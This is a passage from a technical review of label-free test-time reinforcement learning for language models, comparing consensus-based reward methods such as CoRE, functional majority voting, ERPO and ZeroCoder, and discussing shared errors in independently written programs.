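Another approach is to make fewer votes wrong. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaces the vote count with a graph of the 64 solutions. The graph connects only solutions with the same answer, and a connection is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model was confident when it wrote them. All solutions start with equal weight, and in each round those with better-than-average support from their neighbors gain weight while the rest lose it. This continues until one group dominates, and its answer becomes the pseudo-label. Solutions also receive graded rewards instead of 0 or 1, and problems without a coherent group count for less in training.

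This allows a minority to win. Without the adjustment for confidence, a correct group of n solutions beats a wrong group of m if its connections are more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong. Eight correct solutions would need connections 3.3 times as strong as those of 24 wrong ones. Similar wording alone can't produce that ratio, because Mehrish and Vascon's settings keep every connection between 0.55 and 1 before adjusting for confidence. With the confidence gap they measured between correct and wrong solutions, the required ratio falls to just below 1, so the eight can win.

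The experiments covered seven models, from 1.5B to 12B parameters, on the same kind of unlabelled test problems as TTRL. Averaged over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Using the graph without confidence gained 19.5 points, and a confidence-weighted vote without the graph gained 20.5, so CoRE's small advantage came from combining the graph with confidence.

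CoRE's advantage also depended on the problems. It beat majority voting in 13 of 14 runs on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, but lost in six of seven runs on the full set, usually by less than a point. Its largest lead, 7.5 points, came with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test. CoRE scored 28.7% and majority voting 21.2%, while random guessing would score 25%.

Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence helps only if the model tends to be more confident in correct solutions than in wrong ones. If the model confidently repeats the same error, CoRE can strengthen the group of wrong solutions and could even overturn a correct majority.

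## Functional majority voting, which trains on the outputs most programs agree on

Correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote can't compare them as text. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) instead run all the sampled programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs, a method they call functional majority voting (FMV). They used it first to choose one program out of many, and then to train the model that wrote the programs.

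### Agreement by execution

The model samples N programs, and a computer runs each of them on K inputs whose correct outputs the method does not use. FMV drops any program that crashes, runs out of time or returns badly formatted output on even one input. Each remaining program i then gets a score:

S(i) = the number of pairs (j, k), with j ≠ i, for which o(i, k) = o(j, k)

Here o(i, k) is the output of program i on input k, so the score counts how often the other programs return the same output as program i. The method selects the program with the highest score. Programs that agree on only some inputs still add to each other's scores. If the method instead grouped only programs with identical outputs on every input, correct programs that handle one edge case differently would split the vote.

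A second version, pointwise FMV, doesn't choose a program at all. It takes the most frequent output for each input separately and joins these into a target. Suppose that three programs return the following:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | a | b | x | 2 |
| Program 2 | a | y | c | 2 |
| Program 3 | z | b | c | 2 |
| Pointwise target | a | b | c | |

The scores are tied, but the pointwise target is (a, b, c), which no program produced. In training, a program gets a reward of 1 if its outputs match the whole target and 0 otherwise. If (a, b, c) is correct, the first version breaks the tie in favor of a wrong program, and GRPO gives that program an advantage of +1.41. The pointwise version gives all three programs 0, so the model learns nothing from them but isn't pushed towards a mistake. However, the pointwise version can combine outputs from different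 readings of the task into a target that no sensible program would meet.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, prove that partial credit gives a steadier measure of agreement. They compare signal-to-noise ratios, where the ratio is the square of an estimate's mean divided by its variance. If two programs agree on a share μ of all possible inputs and a method tries m of them at random, the ratios are:

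partial credit = mμ / (1 − μ)

all-or-nothing = μ^m / (1 − μ^m)

The partial-credit ratio is always at least m² times the all-or-nothing ratio. With μ = 0.8 and m = 10 inputs, the ratios are 40 and 0.12, respectively. The partial-credit estimate usually falls between 0.67 and 0.93, while the all-or-nothing estimate is 1 about 11% of the time and 0 otherwise.

A steadier measure of agreement does not necessarily measure correctness better. When Menet and colleagues also scored programs on tests written by Qwen3-235B, all-or-nothing scores ranked the programs by correctness slightly better than partial scores did, although partial scores generally led to better choices.

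Partial credit also makes it hard to penalise a rare bug. Menet and colleagues prove that if the similarity of two programs is at least 1 − ε, their consensus scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most √(2ε). When similarity is measured as the share of matching outputs, a counting argument gives a tighter limit of ε. A program that gives wrong outputs on 2% of inputs can therefore score at most 0.02 below a correct one, and it may score higher if other programs have the same bug.

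### Choosing among 64 programs

Launer and colleagues tested FMV on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. A single program by Qwen3-4B-Instruct was correct 30.8% of the time. Using FMV to choose from 64 programs raised this to 41.2%, and 32 programs were enough to pass 40%. At least one of the 64 programs was correct on 48.9% of the problems, so FMV achieved a little over half of the improvement that a perfect selector would have.

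They also compared FMV with two other selectors, on models of 4B and 30B parameters. Semantic voting compares programs as text, using a numerical representation of their meaning. GenCluster groups programs by their outputs, then has a language model judge the groups against each other. On the long-reasoning version of the 4B model, semantic voting raised accuracy from 37.7% to 48.1%, and GenCluster raised it to 52.7%. FMV consistently beat semantic voting and did about as well as GenCluster or better, without using a judge.

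Agreement is not always the best way to choose a program. With models of 120B to 235B parameters, Menet and colleagues consistently got better results by picking the program that passed the most model-written tests. However, their version of agreement compared only passes and failures, which hides whether two failing programs returned the same output.

### Training on the vote

Launer and colleagues then used the vote as a reward, following the TTRL method from mathematics. They trained only the 4B model, with 32 or 128 programs per problem. The table shows results, with standard errors, after training on the full benchmark. "Joint" means the target was the winning program's outputs.

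| Training | Single program correct | Chosen by FMV correct | Any of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 ± 3.2% | 41.2 ± 4.3% | 48.9 ± 1.0% |
| Joint, 32 programs | 34.4 ± 3.8% | 38.9 ± 4.1% | 44.2 ± 4.2% |
| Pointwise, 32 programs | 36.6 ± 3.8% | 40.5 ± 4.3% | 46.6 ± 4.2% |
| Joint, 128 programs | 36.9 ± 3.8% | 40.5 ± 4.2% | 45.0 ± 4.2% |
| Pointwise, 128 programs | 36.8 ± 4.2% | 38.9 ± 3.9% | 46.6 ± 4.2% |

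In another experiment, they trained on a random half of the benchmark and tested on the other half. Single-program accuracy on the unseen problems rose from 31.6 ± 3.1% to 34.3 ± 3.2% with the joint target and 34.5 ± 3.2% with the pointwise one.

The gain from selection is clear, because the ranges of one standard error around 30.8% and 41.2% don't overlap. The effect of training is less certain, because the ranges before and after training overlap in every comparison. On unseen problems, for example, the range is 28.5–34.7% before training and 31.3–37.7% after pointwise training, which is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

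Overlap doesn't prove that training had no effect, either. The errors seem to come mostly from the choice of problems, which are the same before and after training. A problem-by-problem comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't include one.

The decline in the last column is also uncertain. The percentages fit a benchmark of about 131 problems, which would make the decline only three to six problems. On a benchmark of that size, a share near 50% should have a standard error of about 4 points, so the ±1.0 for the untrained model is suspiciously small. Chance also affects which hard problems count as solved. If each program has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 64 programs include a correct one only 47% of the time. All four trained versions declined, which suggests a real narrowing, but they share a starting model and a set of problems, so their declines are not independent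 evidence.

Launer and colleagues conclude that training mostly transfers the benefit of voting to single programs. The model does the compute-heavy sampling during training and afterwards gets some of the benefit from one attempt. Consistent with this, FMV's advantage over a single program shrank from 10.4 points to between 2.1 and 4.5 after training, and no trained model's single program was as accurate as the untrained model's vote. The experiment gives no evidence that training extended the range of problems the model could solve.

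They contrast this with the larger gains from TTRL in mathematics, but the same narrowing can happen there. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also tested Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics and reported that standard TTRL generally raised pass@1 but caused a severe drop in pass@k.

Launer and colleagues argue that the limit arises because wrong programs often agree, so the "Lucky Hit" effect from mathematics doesn't hold. *UCoder* (2025), another method that trains without known solutions, assumes that correct programs return identical outputs and incorrect ones fail in different ways. Launer and colleagues instead saw substantial agreement among wrong programs, which therefore earned rewards, though their paper doesn't report how often. When there are many inputs with varied outputs, a program is unlikely to match a wrong target on all of them by chance, so such matches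 probably come from shared errors. To address this problem, ERPO, the method in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), avoids directly reinforcing the programs that agree most.

The experiment still relied on some trusted data. The inputs came from the benchmark, because Launer and colleagues wanted to study voting separately from the quality of generated inputs. They note that a language model can supply inputs instead, but they did not train that way. Poor inputs could do harm because easy ones let faulty programs agree with correct ones, and ones that break the task's rules could crash a correct program, which FMV would then drop. The experiment also stopped training when performance on a validation set stopped improving, which presumably required correct expected outputs.

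### Shared errors in independently written programs

N-version programming also works best if separately written programs don't share errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

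Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others used the angle formed by three points to check whether they lie on a straight line, but accounted for only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. In the early analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain the pattern.

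The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programs were classroom work and had been tested too little, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the other team had never tested for statistical independence, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had taken part in and which also rejected independence.

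One objection that matters particularly for consensus training is that programs failing on the same input can outvote a correct one only if they return the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson had repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 outputs, much as pointwise FMV does, and the results did not change. But each of those outputs was either true or false, so any two programs that got one wrong gave the same answer. Programs that return lists or large numbers can return many different wrong outputs.

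In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. This was a large improvement, but far smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently at the published rates, which would have brought the average down to about 0.000001.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents built on 23 models, most of them commercial and of unpublished size. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which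 is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages used.

Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures of individual programs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one outlier, which is easier than correcting a mistake that several programs share.

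FMV draws all its programs from one model, which is the least favorable case for voting. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined programs by twelve models, including open ones from 7B to 120B parameters, on 224 competition problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, which are often the tests needed to tell a correct program from a nearly correct one. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic for FMV, because the researchers counted a vote as lost whenever most programs failed, even if the wrong outputs differed.

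### When the task itself is ambiguous

Some shared errors come from a task description that allows more than one reading. Menet and colleagues study this in a setting where a model writes a program and tests, sees the results of running them, and tries again. They compare the model's attempts with the best possible solution and prove a limit on the expected average shortfall over T rounds:

average shortfall ≤ β√(Γ/T) + Δ

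Γ measures the model's uncertainty about what execution will show, and β depends on the number of possible program–test pairs. The first term shrinks as the model learns how the code and its libraries behave. Δ is the loss that remains because the description doesn't fully specify what the program should do, and execution can't reduce it. The proof assumes that the model picks each attempt according to its probability of being the best, so Menet and colleagues regard it as a stylised description of real models.

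Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by comparing feedback from trusted tests with feedback from the model's own tests. For Qwen3-235B, the gap in final accuracy was 31 points on difficult tasks involving many software libraries, 16 points on quantum programming and about zero on LeetCode puzzles. LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs with their correct outputs, which work like a few trusted tests. When they added similar examples and explanations to the quantum tasks, using information from the benchmark's trusted tests, the gain from repeated attempts rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

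The theory doesn't guarantee that agreement leads to the correct program, because all its probabilities are ones the model assigns. If the model usually misreads a problem in the same way, that misreading can still win the vote.

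## ERPO, which uses agreement only to reject programs

Since a misreading can win the vote, a training loop might do better to leave the winners alone and act only on the losers. Jiacheng Xu, Chen and colleagues train models of 4B and 8B parameters this way in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*. Their method, ERPO, makes programs less likely if they disagree with the rest of their group, and usually gives no reward for agreeing. (Jiacheng Xu also led the two-stage tester training described earlier.)

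### Scoring programs on generated inputs

Before training, the model writes ten inputs for each problem, without expected outputs. It writes them one at a time and must explain how each differs from the earlier ones. ERPO adds the example inputs from the problem statement and uses the same set throughout training. Launer and colleagues took their inputs from the benchmark, so ERPO relies on one less piece of trusted data.

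At each step, the model writes 16 programs for a problem, and the loop runs them all on every input. Each program i gets a score between 0 and 1:

s(i) = share of inputs on which program i returns the most frequent output

If several outputs tie for the most votes, they all count. A program that crashes on an input gets no vote or credit for that input, but it keeps its credit for the others.

### The mask and the entropy ceiling

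ERPO computes the usual GRPO advantages from these scores, sets those of the better half of the group to zero, and keeps the rest. Here is a group of four programs for the rounding task, with their outputs on four inputs:

| Program | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | Score | GRPO advantage | ERPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, using `floor(x + 0.5)` | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 | −1.51 | −1.51 |
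| B, using `round(x)` | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0 |
| C, also using `round(x)` | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 | 0 |
| D, using `int(x)` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

If the task requires rounding halves to the nearest even number, B and C are correct and ERPO penalises only wrong programs. If halves should round up, A is the only correct program and gets the largest penalty. ERPO doesn't reward B and C for their shared error, but it still trains the model away from the correct program.

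Penalizing one program also makes others more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training lowers the score of one possible next token, it raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. An alternative with probability 0.4 gets four times the increase of one with probability 0.1. If the model usually writes programs like B and C, much of the probability taken from A will go to them.

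*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method for mathematics that has a safeguard against this. It penalises an answer only if fewer than 12.5% of the solutions reach it and the model was at least as uncertain as average when it wrote them, so a rare answer that the model gives confidently is not penalised. ERPO has no confidence check and relies on the mask. Unlike ERPO, the earlier method also rewards the top answer if at least 37.5% of the solutions reach it and it has a clear lead.

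The mask doesn't always remove every reward. If four programs score 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, it covers only two of the three that fully agree, and the third keeps an advantage of +0.58. This seems to matter little in practice. When Xu and colleagues masked the top 75% instead of the top half, the 4B model's pass@1 fell from 36.7% to 36.4%, and its pass@16 didn't change. Masking only the top 10% lowered pass@1 to 29.8%.

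Repeated penalties create another problem, because they spread probability over more and more alternatives. Entropy measures this spread. It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it is choosing between two equally likely ones. ERPO adds a term to the loss that training minimises:

entropy loss = 0.5 × max(0, H − 0.5)²

H is the model's average entropy per token. The term is 0.02 when H is 0.7 and zero when H is 0.5 or below, so it only limits increases in entropy.

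### How often programs in agreement are wrong

If an input has only one right output, two programs that disagree on it can't both be correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to show that the chance that two sampled programs disagree on an input is at most twice the chance that a single sampled program gets it wrong. No such bound holds in the other direction, because programs can agree on the same wrong output.

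They tested 16 models, from 8B parameters to large commercial systems, on two sets of simple Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. With ten programs per task, disagreement revealed about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was still 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

The bound doesn't identify which program is faulty, so ERPO assumes the one in the minority is. Xu and colleagues checked this assumption against LiveCodeBench's hidden tests. The first row below comes from the untrained models' pass@1.

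| Programs | Qwen3-4B, wrong | Qwen3-8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Score of 0.25 or less | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Score of 0.9 or more | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| Score of 1 | 44.2% | 51.9% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement is a strong sign of a wrong program, while high agreement does not certify a correct one. Both statements are true, but most of the contrast arises because about 74% of all programs were wrong to begin with. High agreement is nearly as informative as low agreement. For the 4B model, the odds that a program is correct are 0.35 to 1 before considering agreement. Full agreement raises them to 1.26 to 1, a factor of 3.6, while a score of 0.5 or less lowers them by a factor of 4.0. For the 8B model, the factors are 2.7 and 3.6.

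Using agreement only to reject programs makes most sense when the model usually fails. If the 4B model's factors stayed the same on easier problems, where 74% of programs were correct, about 91% of the programs in full agreement would be correct, but so would about 41% of those scoring 0.5 or less. Penalising those low-scoring programs would then do much more harm than it does on harder problems.

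The mask also uses each program's rank, not its absolute score. On a problem where most programs agree, a program that scores 0.9 can rank in the lower half and receive a penalty, even though about half of the programs with such scores are correct.

The paper includes one example where the signal works best and one where it is weakest. In the first, the task is to count the arrays that fit certain bounds. On one of the generated inputs, seven of the 16 programs return the right answer, while the other nine split into groups of four, three and two that each agree on a wrong answer. Over all ten inputs, only the seven correct programs score 1, so the mask exempts them and only wrong programs can be penalised.

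The other task is to add up 1 + N + N² + … + N^M and print "inf" if the sum exceeds one billion. All 16 programs agree on all ten inputs, including N = 2 with M = 20 and M = 30. Two of them fail the hidden test with N = 2 and M = 29, where they print the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". Every program still scores 1, so the group provides no training signal.

Generating more inputs per problem made the scores better at separating correct programs from wrong ones, but going beyond ten added little. With one input, a correct program from the 4B model outscored a wrong one in 71% of comparisons, counting ties as half. This rose to 79% with ten inputs and 80% with twenty.

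### Results

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 150 steps on LiveCodeBench's problem statements. They tested the models on the same problems and, without further training, on three other collections of programming problems: CodeContests, CodeForces and TACO. The table shows the 4B model's results, with the other three collections averaged.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@16 | Others pass@1 | Others pass@16 |
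|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% | 13.8% | 25.7% |
| Reward for agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% | 13.3% | 22.1% |
| Penalty for scores below 0.5 | 25.7% | 39.4% | 14.9% | 33.2% |
| Reward for passing public tests | 33.8% | 35.4% | 14.3% | 26.3% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 25.4% | 39.3% |

Rewarding agreement directly raised pass@1 by 1.8 points but lowered pass@16 by 3.5, much as functional majority voting reduced the number of problems that at least one sample solved. ERPO raised both measures by more than ten points. The 8B model also improved with ERPO, from 25.6% to 35.1% in pass@1 and from 34.6% to 50.9% in pass@16. Over three training runs, the 4B model's pass@1 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so its gain was not due to luck in a single run.

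Results on other collections matter because a model's LiveCodeBench score can improve without the model getting better at programming in general. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on half of LiveCodeBench's problems with SDPO, in which a model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a successful program and error messages. The model's score on those problems rose by 18.4 points, even on tests held back from training, but its score on the other half fell by 2.5. ERPO's gains did carry over to other collections, with the 4B model's pass@1 rising from 25.1% to 42.1% on CodeContests and roughly doubling on CodeForces and TACO.

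Training on a benchmark's own problems brought smaller gains in pass@1 on two benchmarks that are less like programming contests. The 4B model went from 35.5% to 39.2% on BigCodeBench and from 22.7% to 27.4% on DS-1000, which tests data science code. Pass@16 rose by more than 12 points on each.

ERPO beat training on public tests, whose expected outputs are trusted. But the two runs also used different update rules, so this result does not show that agreement is a better source of reward than correct outputs. The public-test run rewarded success in the usual way, without ERPO's mask or entropy ceiling. Applying ERPO's update to public-test results would have separated the effect of the reward source from that of the update rule. When Xu and colleagues trained on CodeContests instead, the two methods had about the same pass@1 there, at 42.2% with public tests and 41.5% with ERPO. The gain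 from public tests again did not carry over to other collections.

ERPO's advantage also persists when the model gets many more attempts:

| Attempts per problem | 4B, untrained | 4B, penalty only | 4B, ERPO | 8B, untrained | 8B, ERPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 36.2% | 25.5% | 34.7% |
| 16 | 34.4% | 38.4% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 48.6% |
| 256 | 40.1% | 47.9% | 51.9% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

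The 8B percentages at 256 attempts are consistent with a set of 175 problems, in which case the number solved at least once rose from 70 to 100. On CodeContests, however, ERPO's lead over the penalty-only method shrank from 14.2 points at one attempt to 1.8 at 256, so much of the gain with many attempts may come from the extra variety that penalties produce.

### The collapse without a ceiling

The penalty-only method improved pass@16 at first and then broke down. With the 8B model, entropy grew out of control after about 50 steps and the scores collapsed. The figures above come from the last model saved before such a collapse. Zhu, Xia and colleagues saw a milder decline in mathematics, where training only on wrong solutions noticeably reduced performance after hundreds of steps, even though they knew the correct answers.

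The entropy ceiling probably prevents this, but the evidence is indirect. ERPO differs from the penalty-only method both in its ceiling and in how it selects and weighs penalties, and Xu and colleagues did not run ERPO without a ceiling. They compared ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on the 8B model. All three improved both measures, but the lowest slowed training, and the scores rose quickly and then fell with the highest.

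The ceiling of 0.5 was chosen using LiveCodeBench scores, which depend on trusted tests, so the main results are not entirely free of labels. The effect is probably small, since every ceiling helped and 0.5 also worked without adjustment on the 4B model and on other benchmarks. Still, someone starting with a different model and no trusted tests could not directly check that 0.5 was low enough.

### Where the improvement may come from

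ERPO does more than give single programs the benefit of voting, which Launer and colleagues concluded is mostly what training on agreement does. A single program from the trained 4B model was correct 36.2% of the time, while a perfect selector choosing among 32 programs from the untrained model would have reached only 35.9%. The choice of training problems made little difference. The 4B model scored 42.1% on CodeContests after training on LiveCodeBench and 41.6% after training on CodeContests itself.

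Both results suggest that ERPO brought out a general ability that the models already had. For Qwen3 models, an obvious candidate is the ability to reason at length before answering. These models can also answer directly, and Xu and colleagues used this "non-thinking" mode. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 235B model scores 70.7% on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench with thinking and 35.3% without.

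In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training in non-thinking mode can bring thinking mode back. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on mathematics problems with known correct answers. The 8B model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, its responses became almost three times as long, and its internal activations moved towards those of thinking mode. A small part of the activations separates the two modes, and resetting that part to its original values removed 75% of the gain.

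Penalties seem especially good at triggering this change. When Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode only by penalizing its wrong solutions, it reached 94.0% on the MATH test set, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Training only by rewarding correct solutions brought no improvement. ERPO's advantage over rewarding agreement fits the same pattern, so it may come as much from how Qwen3 responds to penalties as from the reliability of low scores.

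The penalties probably can't be arbitrary, though. In a single training step on the 8B model, Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that penalising wrong answers moved the activations towards thinking mode, while shuffling the advantages among the answers to each problem moved them slightly away. If ERPO works in the same way, its scores must contain enough information about correctness to move the activations in the right direction. No one has tested this explanation on ERPO. A simple first test would be to compare the length of the reasoning that accompanies the programs before and after training.

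A run with random scores but the same mask and ceiling would test more directly how much agreement contributes. This control is particularly important for Qwen models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly reports that training on incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen3-8B but did not improve Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

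The evidence for ERPO on code comes from two sizes of Qwen3, both with a thinking mode. Some evidence from mathematics suggests that penalties based on disagreement can help other models too. Yan and colleagues applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reached 21.9% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 10.0% for ordinary majority voting.

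## ZeroCoder, which trains coder and tester on each other's output

ERPO trains only the coder, and its test inputs never change. ZeroCoder also trains the tester, so that the tests can get harder as the programs get better. Fan and colleagues use a single model for both roles and tried the method at 1.5B, 4B and 7B parameters. The label-free version uses no reference solutions or trusted tests, and all its rewards come from running the model's programs on the model's tests.

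### One training step

For each problem, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and the loop runs every program on every test. The selector then uses the resulting passing matrix to pick programs. The coder receives a reward of 1 for each program picked and 0 for each of the others.

To reward the tester, the loop draws one of the selected programs at random and uses it as a stand-in for a reference solution:

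tester reward = agreement + λ × mutation score + format penalty

Agreement is 1 if the stand-in passes the test and 0 otherwise. The mutation score is the share of altered copies of the stand-in, about 13 on average, that fail the test. The format penalty is −1 if the test can't run. The mutation score's weight, λ, rises from 1 to 1.5 during training because Fan and colleagues want the tester to learn to write valid tests first and discriminating ones later. `assert True` gets a reward of 1, while a test that the stand-in passes and half of the copies fail gets 1.5 at the start and 1.75 at the end. Unlike Code-A1's tester, ZeroCoder's gets no reward when the coder's own programs fail.

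As printed, the formula rewards impossible tests. Every altered copy fails a test such as `nearest(2.5) == -1`, so that test would earn λ, as much as `assert True` earns at the start and more than it earns later. The actual loop probably gives no mutation credit to a test that the stand-in fails. Fan and colleagues print the same definition for the mutation score they use in evaluation, but their results don't fit it. The untrained 7B model's tests score only 6.2% on LiveCodeBench, although the reference program fails 15.6% of them. If each of those invalid tests counted as catching every copy, the score would be at least 15.6%.

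### The filter on matrix rank

Before training, the model writes programs and tests once for each of the 5,000 training problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems. The loop keeps a problem only if its passing matrix has a rank of at least 2. Rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. In a table of zeros and ones, it has a simple meaning at the low end:

- The rank is 0 if every program fails every test.
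- It is 1 if all the programs that pass anything pass the same tests.
- It is 2 or more if at least two programs pass different, non-empty sets of tests.

The filter is meant to remove problems on which all the programs would get the same reward, since GRPO would learn nothing from them. It also removes some useful problems. If four programs pass every test and four fail every test, the rewards would differ, but the rank is only 1, so the filter removes the problem.

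For the 7B model, only 2,615 of the 5,000 matrices had a rank of at least 1, so on nearly half of the problems no program passed a single test. The paper's text gives the number of problems that passed the filter as 1,396 for the 4B model and 990 for the 7B model, but its table of filtering results swaps the two numbers. Either way, training lasts 150 steps of 32 problems each, so it goes through the filtered set between three and five times. Filtering improved the results, but a threshold of 4 left only a few hundred problems and worked less well.

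The filter also removes problems on which every program behaves the same way. The programs disagree on the remaining problems, so the choice of selector matters.

### MaxPass, CodeT and B4

MaxPass selects the programs that pass the most tests. This is the best-of-N rule that CURE uses after training, so it needs μ to be positive. It can also fail when there are many wrong programs, since one of them may by luck pass as many tests as a correct program.

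Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, also take agreement among programs into account. They put programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and give each group a score:

CodeT score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

An example from the CodeT paper shows why it can help to count how many programs agree. The task is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 generated tests, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226. MaxPass would choose the faulty group because it passed more tests. CodeT multiplies the number of tests passed by the number of programs in the group, so the correct group scores 13,298 and the faulty one 6,780. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, whose size OpenAI has not published, using CodeT to choose from 100 programs raised accuracy on HumanEval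 from 47.0% to 65.8%.

CodeT assumes that wrong programs are diverse and rarely agree. When Chen and colleagues tested it with a weaker model, code-cushman-001, the group CodeT ranked first was wrong on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems even though the model had written at least one correct program. They attributed about 20% of these failures to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed edge cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem. In one case, the description asked for the "sum( first index value, last index value)" of a list. Four programs that added up the whole list outranked three that correctly added only the first and last values.

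B4 treats the choice as a problem of statistical inference. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, start from the same assumptions as the CURE analysis, but treat p_01 and p_00, the rates at which wrong programs pass valid and invalid tests, as unknown. (They are a different team from CodeT's, and three of them also worked on ZeroCoder.) For each group, B4 asks how probable the whole passing matrix would be if that group were the correct one, averaged over the possible values of the unknown rates. The result is a product of four beta functions:

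B4 score = B(a + 1, b + 1) × B(c + 1, d + β₀) × B(x + α, N − x + 1) × B(y + α, M − y + 1)

- N is the number of programs and M the number of tests.
- x is the number of programs in the group, and y is the number of tests they pass.
- a and b count the passes and failures of all the other programs on those y tests.
- c and d count the other programs' passes and failures on the remaining tests.
- B(p, q) is the beta function, which equals (p − 1)!(q − 1)!/(p + q − 1)! for whole numbers.

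A large α favors large groups that pass many tests, much as CodeT does. A large β₀ corresponds to assuming that wrong programs hardly ever pass invalid tests. In B4(4,3), β₀ is 10⁴ and α is 10³. This β₀ implies that a wrong program passes an invalid test about once in 10,000 tries. Chen and colleagues found that the rate was close to zero on most HumanEval problems. But their simulations used a default rate of 10%, based on programs and tests by the 16B model CodeGen. This suggests that the rate is far higher on some problems.

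In tests with five models on problems where only some of the sampled programs were correct, B4's accuracy was 6–7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms, and MaxPass was usually well behind both. Menet and colleagues found a different ranking with Qwen3-235B and ten samples. A version of MaxPass with partial credit beat B4 by 35.4% to 33.2% on tasks involving many libraries and by 63.2% to 60.6% on quantum programming, and the two tied on LeetCode puzzles. The best selector therefore depends on the model, the task and probably the number of samples.

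### How a shared misreading wins

Suppose that the task is to count the numbers in a list that are at most n. Two programs do this correctly, and three misread "at most n" as "less than n". The tester writes four tests, two of which contain the same misreading:

| Programs | `count([1, 9], 5) == 1` | `count([5], 5) == 1` | `count([5, 1], 5) == 1` | `count([5, 5], 5) == 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
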